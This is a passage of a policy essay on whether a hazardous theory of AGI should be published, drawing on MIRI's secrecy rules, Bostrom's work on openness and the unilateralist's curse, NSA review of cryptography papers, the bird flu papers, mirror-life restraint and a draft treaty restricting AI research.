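Taylor (2021), in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, describes the period around 2017, more than a year before MIRI announced that it would keep most results private. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, had close ties to MIRI.) MIRI's leaders had come to expect AGI sooner, and many researchers moved to secret projects that Taylor learned almost nothing about. MIRI told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, since someone on a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. Instead, they were to talk to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. When Taylor wanted to write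 a blog post estimating when AGI would arrive, people discouraged her, saying that a real discussion of the subject would make AGI arrive sooner.

Her follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), adds that the secrecy hid the information needed to judge whether it was necessary. She recalls an exchange that implied MIRI already knew of a working design for an AGI, and that she could come up with one herself fairly quickly just by thinking. MIRI probably had no such design, since it later called its main research programme largely a failure, but she had no way to find out. A secrecy rule intended for AI designs can also shield people from ordinary questions. She describes people in the wider community citing information hazards as a reason to keep quiet about the circumstances of a death.

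Taylor had a psychotic episode in October 2017 and believes that the secrecy contributed to it. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander mainly blamed the influence of a circle outside MIRI, though he said he lacked hard evidence for all of his points. Taylor rejected his explanation. Readers can't determine the cause from these accounts, but her description of the secrecy rules doesn't depend on what caused the episode.

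Several people defended the rules. One pointed out that government and military contractors routinely allow employees to discuss a secret project only with colleagues who need to know about it. Taylor answered that MIRI's rule concealed hardly anything except who had a secret project. Researchers could have admitted to having one without saying what it was, and she took the stricter rule as a sign of some other purpose, such as control. Her criticism of the rule is convincing, but her inference about its purpose is weaker, because cautious people often make rules that are stricter than necessary. Someone else had the impression that many researchers liked saying nothing because it was simpler than remembering what they could say, but Taylor replied that they had no choice.

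A better defence is that a group may not have time to learn how to keep secrets once it discovers that it has a dangerous one. It makes sense to practise early, while mistakes do little harm. But a group that practises for years suffers all the drawbacks of secrecy throughout, and may never have anything to protect.

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy thought MIRI had definitely produced valuable public research. She counted this as some evidence against the worst interpretation of Taylor's account, but not as an excuse for treating anyone badly. Taylor agreed about the early years and said she had done some of her best research there, including work on logical induction. But she thought MIRI had published much less of value since 2017, and she doubted that its private work was as good. A policy of not publishing would lead to fewer publications anyway, so the decline is weak evidence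 about the quality of the private work, which donors also found hard to judge.

### Average progress and rare ideas

AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that strict norms about information hazards slow safety research more than capability research. Capability researchers build freely on each other's work, get quick feedback from experiments and usually have better mentors. If the much smaller safety field confines its ideas to a few trusted people, it will fall further behind. The largest AI companies have become more secretive, which weakens the contrast, but their employees can still share results with many more colleagues than a small safety group has.

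People who favour secrecy often suggest a circle of trusted insiders who can read everything. Millidge expects such a circle to be too busy deciding what everyone else may read, and he expects most of the important insights to come from people outside it. Einstein could not have contributed to theoretical physics while working at the Swiss patent office if the professors at a few elite universities had kept the subject to themselves. If the machine-learning experts of 2012 had shared later advances only with each other, they would have shut out nearly everyone who has improved the field since.

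The harm from secrecy grows quickly with the number of insights a safe design needs. If it needs five, and each has an independent 70% chance of occurring to one of the insiders, they will come up with all five only 17% of the time.

One critic replied that progress depends on a few compact ideas, such as quantum mechanics or Claude Shannon's theory of information. A few people find such an idea, and many others then work out what follows from it, which takes skill but is fairly straightforward. On this view, who gets the rare idea matters more than how efficiently the average researcher works. If the idea reaches a capability field with ten times as many people as the safety field, capability researchers can do the follow-up work about ten times as fast.

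Millidge's supporters answered that much of the difficulty is in the follow-up. Deep learning succeeded largely through more computing power and data, and theory still lagged behind the results.

The participants then argued about whether Shannon had been ahead of everyone else. One thought nobody else had been close to his main results, which concern how much information a noisy channel can carry. Another thought someone would soon have followed, because Shannon was one of the first people to need those results. One wrong letter can make an encrypted message unreadable, whereas a reader can usually guess the right word in an ordinary telegram. Both sides could agree that the transistor was different, since several groups were already working on a problem everyone could see.

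That contrast affects how long a withheld theory would stay secret. An idea that solves a problem nobody has noticed may stay hidden for a long time. Everyone in the field now knows that AGI is worth pursuing, but they may not know which piece is missing.

Millidge and his critic are mostly talking about different results. The critic gives a good reason to withhold a rare, compact idea that would greatly advance AI capabilities, but that reason doesn't apply to the routine work that makes up most of safety research, where Millidge's argument is strongest. The two kinds of result are hard to tell apart early. Another participant noted that people who make these decisions get very little feedback, so someone can be bad at them for years without noticing.

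### Bostrom on openness

Bostrom's paper treats openness as several separate choices, because a developer can publish its safety methods and keep its code private, or the reverse. He expected almost any kind of openness to do good in the short run by letting more people use existing techniques at little cost, but he thought the effect would be small because so much was already public.

Over a somewhat longer period, the effects are less clear. Companies might invest less in research if competitors could copy the results immediately, but they would also waste less on duplicated work and patent disputes. Bostrom couldn't say whether a general rule of openness would speed up AI. He thought a single laboratory choosing to be more open probably would speed it up, especially if it worked on basic theory.

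Bostrom considers two long-run problems: how to make a very advanced AI do what its designers intend, and how to get the people who control it to use it for the common good. If openness speeds up AI development, there is less time to solve either. Safety researchers already tend to share their work, so more openness would mostly help other researchers. Bostrom gave this concern little weight because he expected openness to change the pace only modestly.

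He worried more that openness would make the race closer, since leads are short when everybody has the same algorithms. If a safety mechanism takes six months to design and test once the rest of the AI works, a developer with a one-year lead can finish it and stay ahead. If a developer with a three-month lead did the same, a less careful rival would overtake it. A short lead causes the same problem if the safe version of an AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

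Bostrom clearly favours openness about safety techniques, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. He also favours openness about a project's goals and governance, because rivals who expect to share in the benefits have less reason to rush. Openness about capabilities helps governments and the public prepare, but it may also intensify the race.

His answer on scientific results and code depends on when advanced AI arrives. If it is still far off, anything published now would probably have spread by the time it mattered, so a laboratory could share its work at first and stop later. He points out that this plan has a weakness, because a promise to share means little if the developer can withdraw it. Openness was part of OpenAI's brand when he was writing, but by 2023 the company was keeping its methods secret.

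An enabling theory is a scientific result that arrives late, so Bostrom's reasoning implies that its discoverer should keep it private. He would still want the discoverer to share the safety techniques, but that is possible only if others can understand them without the theory. His compromise therefore depends on premise 4, that researchers can separate hazardous theory from the work needed for safety.

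### What attackers and defenders gain

People debating GPT-2's release borrowed many ideas from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the security field's term for warning a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Aaron Gokaslan, who had helped rebuild the model, objected that security researchers often wait only about a month before going public. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined whether the comparison holds, and asked when publishing research helps people misuse it more than it helps others prevent the misuse.

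Shevlane and Dafoe first consider whether attackers would get the knowledge without the publication, either by discovering it themselves or by learning it from other attackers. If so, publishing it adds little danger. They do not accept the related excuse that some other researcher is about to publish the same thing, because everyone in a field could say this about everyone else. They want researchers to ask what decision the whole field should make.

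The danger also depends on whether attackers can use a published result. They have to find and understand it, and they may need equipment or skills that the paper doesn't provide. Sometimes they can use defensive research too, for example by studying a detector to learn how to avoid it.

Publication therefore makes the most difference to people who are capable enough to use a result but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". If only a handful of the world's best scientists could discover the result, the zone extends up to include nearly all experts. If the result is very easy to use, as with ready-made code for breaking into a computer, the zone extends down to include people with little skill. An enabling theory of the kind Byrnes expects would be hard to find and easy to use, so the zone would include nearly everyone with a suitable computer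 and some training.

Defenders gain from a publication if they learn something from it that they can use and would not have learned otherwise. The gain also depends on how many more people start looking for a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. All of these factors favor disclosing software flaws, which is why disclosure usually makes software safer. The table compares a software flaw with an enabling theory.

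| | Flaw in a program | Enabling theory of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Would others find it anyway? | Often, because people find new flaws all the time | Perhaps not for years, unless a related discovery points the way |
| What else does a user need? | Sometimes nothing but the published code | Computing power, perhaps not much of it |
| How long does a fix take? | Often a few weeks | Nobody knows |
| How does the fix spread? | Often by automatic update | Every builder has to choose to use it |

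In some other fields, disclosure helps defenders less than it does in software. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, since the only complete remedy was to give up master keys, one building at a time. Publishing a design for a uranium centrifuge in the 1960s would have helped some countries build bombs without helping anyone defend against them.

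Attacks that use AI are often hard to defend against because they exploit people's ordinary habits. Criminals once used a machine-generated voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone, and no software update can change the fact that people recognise each other by voice. Automatic detection also has limits. The team that built Grover, a model designed to write fake news for research, found that the articles its detector let through were harder to detect afterwards, unless the detector could train on many of them.

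Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They leave out the other benefits of science, so a result could be worth publishing even if publication makes misuse worse.

Their framework is mainly about people who intend harm, but a short appendix applies it to careless users. For them, the main remedy is to fix the technology, which its inventors can do before publishing or leave to others afterwards. Their example is a text generator that produces offensive language, which its makers could hold back until they had fixed it. The argument for withholding an enabling theory has the same form, but the wait would be much longer.

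Safety researchers are the most obvious defenders who could use a published enabling theory, but they might not finish in time. In the delay model, publication leads to a dangerous AGI within a year on average, while withholding gives safety a 25% chance of coming first. To have the same chance after publication, safety researchers would have to finish in three years on average instead of 20. Publication would bring many more people into the work, but a nearly sevenfold increase in speed is a lot to expect.

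Someone else could try to use the theory to build an AGI that would protect people from carelessly built ones. But they would need to be able to trust it, and safety researchers have not yet worked out how to make an AGI trustworthy.

Governments could act sooner by controlling the sale and use of powerful computers. They would need to know that the theory exists and what hardware it requires to do this, but not how it works. A private warning could give them most of the benefit with much less of the risk, though every person who knows the theory exists makes rediscovery more likely.

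### Open development and the concentration of power

Goertzel rejected the premises of the Singularity Institute's argument in 2010 and has run his own AGI project, OpenCog, as open-source software. Open development makes sense for someone who doubts that an AGI would suddenly surpass human ability. The early systems would be weak enough to study safely, and their builders would learn how machines acquire values by observing them. With more people watching, somebody would notice problems sooner, and no group could put its own interests into the design without others seeing.

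Watching early systems helps only if the danger grows gradually. GPT-2's staged release had the same weakness. If the danger appears suddenly, many groups will have learned from the open project how to build a dangerous system before anyone sees the problem. Goertzel's case is therefore stronger for the weak systems he expected to come first than for a theory that leads straight to a powerful one.

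The worry about power doesn't depend on how AGI develops. Krakovna wrote in *Clopen AI* (2016) that many people are justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI and determine its values. A group that keeps an enabling theory secret has that power if it also intends to use the theory. Taylor recalled Nate Soares of MIRI discussing a plan in which an AI built for one narrow task would help to create an emulated human. She thought this would let a small group take over the world. Soares replied that the plan was only an example and that the group didn't have to be MIRI, which would not reassure anyone who expects to be outside the group.

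OpenAI's founders had proposed openness instead. Elon Musk said in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group would have it to itself. Bostrom agrees that openness makes it harder for one developer to monopolise the benefits, but he doubts that many AIs would restrain each other. Developers who start from the same published code may copy the same flaw. Even a stable balance between AIs need not be good for people, just as competition among many humans did not help the other human species that once shared the planet.

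Openness can also help a small group to take control. A large organisation has an enormous advantage when every developer has to make every discovery itself, but if everyone shares everything except the last insight, anyone might have that insight. Suppose a group of 10 competes with a group of 100. The small group wins 9% of the time if each group's chance is proportional to its size, as it might be in an open field, but only 1% of the time if each group's chance is proportional to the square of its size, as it might be in a closed one. This matters most if computers are already powerful enough and only an idea is missing, the situation that makes an enabling theory so dangerous. If computing power is the bottleneck, sharing ideas favours whoever owns the most hardware, usually large companies and governments.

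A group that withholds a theory can reduce worries about its power by being open about its goals and governance, as Bostrom suggests. It can also choose not to build anything with the theory. Outsiders would have to take its word for much of this unless it let someone check.

### The cost in the delay model

The delay model gives a rough idea of how much these costs matter. Suppose that secrecy halves the rate of safety progress, from 0.05 a year to 0.025, while rediscovery stays at 0.10 and leaks at 0.05. Duplication alone cut the speed by about a third in the example with ten approaches, and slower correction of mistakes could plausibly account for the rest. The chance that safety comes first falls from 25% to

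0.025 / (0.025 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 14%

This is still nearly three times the 5% chance with publication, if builders who have the theory need only a year. But they might need longer. With the slowdown, publication would do as well as withholding if builders needed 3.3 years on average, compared with 6.7 years without it. On these numbers, secrecy is worth the slowdown for a theory that a small group could turn into an AGI within a year or two, but not for a result that would still leave builders five years of work.

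## Who should decide what is published

Someone has to judge whether publishing a result would leave AGI builders with one year of work or five, and people who study the same result will disagree. The second half of premise 5 is that others can trust somebody to make this judgement. Without such a person or institution, the decision falls to whoever is most eager to publish.

### The most optimistic finder

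Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied what happens when several well-meaning people can each release a result. Each estimates the release's value to the world and publishes if the estimate is positive. One release is enough, so the outcome depends on the highest estimate, not the average. Auctions have the same problem, because the winning bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize most.

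In the model, the true value of publishing is V, and each of N finders sees V plus a random error. F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. If V is negative, a finder publishes by mistake when the error is larger than −V, which has the probability

p = 1 − F(−V)

The chance that at least one finder does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula as for careless builders.

Suppose that publication is harmful by one unit and that the finders' errors in estimating that harm follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one unit. Each finder then has a 16% chance of publishing. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 58% with five finders and 97% with 20. This happens even though no finder is selfish and their estimates are too pessimistic as often as they are too optimistic.

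The chance of a mistaken release depends on how large the harm is compared with the errors in people's estimates of it. If the harm were three units and the errors stayed the same size, five finders would release the result less than 1% of the time. An enabling theory could do enormous harm, but people's estimates of that harm also differ enormously, as they did in the exchange of 2010. If the errors grow along with the harm, the chance of a mistaken release stays high.

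Bostrom and colleagues suggest three kinds of remedy. In one, the finders share their evidence and reasoning, which may settle the disagreement, although they may disagree about whether to share a dangerous result at all. In another, each finder corrects for the unilateralist's curse without consulting the others, by asking what it would mean if everyone else who had the result had decided against publishing. If results are good as often as bad, and their values vary about as much as the finders' errors in estimating them, two finders should each publish only when their estimate is above 0.54 units. For four finders, the cutoff is 1 unit.

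Finally, the finders can keep their own opinions and let somebody else decide. They could follow an existing law or custom, or hold a majority vote. If they can't communicate, each could imagine how a vote would go and act on the result. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest finder decide, would remove the bias towards publication, because only one estimate would count.

The table applies the same assumptions to five finders under different rules.

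| Rule | Chance of publishing a result that is harmful by one unit | Chance of publishing a result that is beneficial by one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may publish | 58% | more than 99.9% |
| Each publishes only if their estimate is above one unit | 11% | 97% |
| One chosen person decides | 16% | 84% |
| The majority decides | 3% | 97% |
| Everyone must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

A majority vote does well on both counts. Requiring unanimity, as Conjecture did for releasing a secret project, blocks 58% of the good results. A group that thinks one mistake could be fatal may reasonably accept that loss.

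A vote also requires deciding who can vote. Limiting it to people capable of releasing the result would exclude everyone who thought the work too dangerous to learn, which for a theory of AGI would include many of the people most worried about it. Billions of people would bear the risk, but nobody can ask them about a secret theory without revealing that it exists. None of these rules binds a discoverer the others don't know about.

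### What deference might suppress

Bostrom and colleagues raise the main objection themselves. Much of what people now recognise as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have stopped them. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. If he had imagined a vote among those people and followed the result, he would have kept quiet. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its case against deference on this historical record.

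The historical record may mislead, because people remember the mavericks who turned out to be right. A wider electorate might also have supported Ellsberg. Bostrom and colleagues add that scholars in the past were probably too deferential for other reasons, so the unilateralist's curse may have offset a bias against publishing. Scientists now win prizes for being first and need less encouragement to publish. Past experience is also a poor guide to releases that might kill everyone, because nobody would have survived to record one.

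*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse need not affect every group whose members can act alone, because people who know how fallible they are, and know that others face the same choice, will already be cautious. In the second row of the table, such caution reduces harmful releases from 58% to 11% even though no one communicates. But each finder has to guess how many others there are, and the history of nuclear fission suggests that researchers guess badly.

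### Cryptographers and the National Security Agency

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, took part in an early experiment with letting outsiders review papers before publication. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) begins its account in 1977, when an NSA employee, giving only his home address, wrote to warn the organisers of a conference that presenting certain cryptography papers might break arms export law. The conference went ahead, and the NSA's director later denied that the agency had tried to suppress academic work.

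In October of that year, George Davida's university applied for a patent on an encryption device he had invented. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him not to reveal the device's principles to anyone except federal agents, under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It gave no reasons and did not say how long the order would last. After public protests, it withdrew the order in June 1978.

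A study group of nine, including mathematicians, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer, then looked for an arrangement that both sides could accept. It rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearance and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary. It proposed a voluntary system in which authors would send a paper to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The NSA would reply promptly and explain any objections as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. The author wouldn't have to accept the outcome. Davida, the only member to dissent, thought it too hard to separate basic research from directly usable knowledge, and feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review.

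By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It objected to two, and the parties settled both to everyone's satisfaction. The NSA achieved this good record under unusually favourable conditions. The field had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The agency also understood the subject as well as the researchers did. No government agency has comparable expertise in AGI. If reviewers objected to AI papers at the same rate, a single conference with 5,000 papers would produce more than 200 disputes.

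The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough might slip through. A paper setting out an enabling theory would be a blockbuster. Before the review began, outsiders had already published cryptography's blockbusters, public-key cryptography and the RSA method, which GCHQ was keeping secret. In 1980 the NSA warned that publishing the results of new projects by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of RSA, could seriously harm national security, and suggested that they discuss funding with the agency. The National Science Foundation funded both projects anyway, after asking Adleman to give it up to 60 days to review any result that might need to be secret.

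The arrangement worked only if everyone who had a copy of a paper chose to cooperate. In 1989 the NSA objected to a paper by Ralph Merkle, a cryptographer at Xerox. John Gilmore, a programmer who had obtained a copy, posted it online. The National Academies report *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) still lists NSA review of papers for open meetings among the causes of conflict between academic and government cryptographers.

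### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on the H5N1 bird flu virus to *Science* and *Nature*. Both teams had produced forms of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. The US government, which had helped pay for the work, asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity whether the journals should publish the papers.

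In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It could only advise, but the journals delayed publication while the government looked for a way to give the full papers to researchers with a good reason to read them. Officials found no workable system. They would have had to decide who qualified, and export and freedom of information laws were also obstacles.

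In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, though the pause eventually lasted about a year. In February a World Health Organization meeting made up mostly of flu researchers favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March the board reviewed revised versions and changed its advice, voting unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. Michael Osterholm, who was in the minority, complained that officials had arranged the agenda and speakers to produce that outcome. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*, and granted it in April. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

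The restriction delayed the details by about half a year. Part of the problem was that the review came after the experiments were finished, journal reviewers had read the papers, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011. The US government later moved its controls to an earlier stage, and from 2014 to 2017 it paused new funding for some experiments of this kind.

The failed compromise matters for an enabling theory because Soares and Leake wanted the same arrangement, in which only trusted researchers could read a result. The flu researchers could not set up such a system in the few months before the decision, even with help from governments, journals and an expert board. Someone who discovers a theory of AGI would probably need to have one in place beforehand.

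### Mirror life

Most molecules of life come in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand, and living things use mainly one of them. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to stop it, and the predators of bacteria might not recognise it as food. In December 2024 a group of scientists (38, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*) warned in *Science* against creating such an organism and published a 299-page technical report in support. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of them had once had making mirror organisms as a long-term goal, but their own analysis changed their minds.

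The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria published a detailed account of the danger. This risked drawing attention to it, but they thought nobody could build a mirror bacterium for at least ten years, and they needed to dissuade everyone who might try. They asked their colleagues not to build the organism, but did not ask them to stop studying mirror molecules, which may lead to longer-lasting drugs.

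So far the restraint seems to have held. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reported in July that no research group was known to be trying to make a mirror organism, although the EU, the US and China had all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. Experts thought making one would take another 10 to 30 years, so nobody has yet had to give up an organism they could soon make.

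It is harder to decide which neighbouring research should stop. Some biologists make mirror molecules, and others are trying to build an ordinary cell from scratch. Their combined results could make a mirror bacterium possible even if neither group wants one. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board warned that laboratories had already made enzymes that copy mirror genetic material, and that further progress could lower the cost and let more people attempt the remaining steps. This is premise 4 in another field. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* finds no established way to decide which studies to restrict and which only to monitor. In November, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) was still explaining the basic facts so that governments could start from a common understanding.

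Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* asks whether the stakes in AI are too high for its developers to follow the biologists' example. Money is a large part of the difficulty, because AI companies would have to give up their next product, while the biologists gave up a distant goal that hardly anyone was waiting to buy. The biologists could also specify what to avoid, but AI researchers don't agree on which system would be the first dangerous one.

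### Guidance for AI researchers

AI has no equivalent of the NSA's review, and its professional bodies mostly ask authors to think about consequences. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required every paper to include a statement about its effects on society. The next year it replaced the requirement with questions in a checklist. In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, published six recommendations. It asked authors to describe possible harms, research leaders to look for them early in a project, and conferences to send worrying papers to a separate review.

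Such statements can be thoughtful. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) acknowledges in its statement that limits on new algorithms would delay the benefits of AI along with the risks, and explains why some delay may be worthwhile. But a conference can do little to keep a hazardous paper from readers, because AI researchers usually post their papers online before any reviewer sees them and can leave them there if the conference rejects them. The biology journals that agreed in 2003 to screen papers for possible misuse had more power because they controlled the main route to readers in their field.

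### What US law allows

In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to stop publication. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind AI models but not the models' weights, the numbers that training produces. In their view, classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint. They offer their analysis as a starting point for further work, and no court has decided the question.

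If they are right, the government could control a finished model more easily than the theory behind it. Government control of an enabling theory would then have the same weakness as GPT-2's staged release, in which OpenAI withheld the model but not the method.

Nuclear weapons are the main exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making them is secret from the moment it exists until the government decides to release it. Lawyers call this the "born secret" rule. It applies even to someone who works the information out privately without seeing a classified document.

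The rule has hardly been tested in court. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which only four governments were thought to know. Its staff had worked out the mechanism and believed that secrecy kept nuclear policy in the hands of a small elite. A federal judge temporarily blocked the article, but similar material appeared elsewhere and the government dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule is constitutional. Bostrom and colleagues use the article as an example of the unilateralist's curse, because one small group was enough to release what four governments had separately decided to keep secret.

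The born-secret rule covers only nuclear information, and Congress would have to pass a new law to extend it to AI. Other existing laws could cover some cases. The Invention Secrecy Act, which the Patent Office used against Davida, applies to inventors who seek a patent, so it would not affect someone who posted a theory online without seeking one. Export law can treat telling a foreigner about a controlled technology as an export. The government has used this law to restrict talks at scientific meetings inside the country, but the rules now generally exempt published research. A government can also attach conditions to its grants, but the largest AI companies don't depend on grants.

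No government is publicly known to have banned the publication of AI theory by late 2026. In January 2025 the United States announced export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it withdrew them in May, and they would not have covered published weights. Since 2020 China has required licences to export certain AI techniques, including some used to recommend content, but the rule concerns transfers abroad. Secret orders may exist, since an effective one would leave little public trace.

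### An agreement to restrict research

MIRI's Technical Governance Team wants governments to go much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

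The drafters accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think limits on hardware would soon fail without such restrictions. They assume that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, 10^22 operations would achieve what 10^24 achieves now. Sixteen H100s would need two years for the larger run and about a week for the smaller one. A month later, the same team estimated catch-up rates of 16 to 60 times a year, which would shorten the four years to between one and two. A sudden insight could be worse, since it might come without warning.

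*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* finds that only very tight limits on computing power would greatly slow the discovery of new algorithms. It suggests combining such limits with legal restrictions.

Article VIII of the draft agreement restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. A technical body would sort restricted work into "controlled" research, which governments would monitor, and "prohibited" research, which they would have to prevent. Countries could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. The article would clearly cover a theory that made simple-goal AGI easy to build, even if the theory was unrelated to today's methods. An earlier version, *Article VIII*, restricted all research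 into kinds of AI beyond machine learning, while the later one applies only to work that would bring superintelligence materially closer or make the agreement harder to verify.

To enforce these limits, each country would set up an agency that kept in touch with researchers and punished violations. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, and some organisations would have auditors on site. The agreement would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. If sanctions and other pressure failed, a country could sabotage or attack the facilities of anyone building superintelligence.

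The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so watching them seems feasible. But tens of millions of people may have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. The drafters acknowledge that a few researchers using ordinary computers and a different approach to AI would be much harder to detect than a large project. The agreement is therefore weakest at preventing the discovery that Byrnes expects. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check that countries obey limits on research, from search warrants to reviews of training code. Some are not ready for use, and others may turn out to be undesirable.

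Some critics think a ban on research would damage safety work too much. They would rather let AI systems become somewhat more capable under close supervision, study them and use them to help make later systems safe. The drafters reply that early AGIs may be neither trustworthy nor controllable, and that systems capable enough to solve the safety problem may already be too dangerous to build. Other critics doubt that an agreement to ban research could last for decades, because a single large country could withdraw at any time.

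The draft also leaves the most difficult judgement, which research to prohibit, to a committee. A precise list of prohibited research would help people find the dangerous ideas. The draft suggests a list of permitted methods for medium-sized training runs, which partly avoids this problem but forbids any new method until the committee approves it. Surprise inspections would need the agreement of the whole governing council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. Unless a country under suspicion loses its vote, either could block an inspection of its own laboratories.

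The agreement's drafters concede that tracking researchers and centralising computers could help an authoritarian government. They consider the alternative worse, because a private company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. They also concede that the political will for the agreement does not exist yet.

One of its less noticed provisions would have each country create a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries, so that a responsible person who stumbled on an enabling theory could give it to people with the authority and means to contain it. The discoverer would still have to recognise what they had found and trust two rival governments with it.
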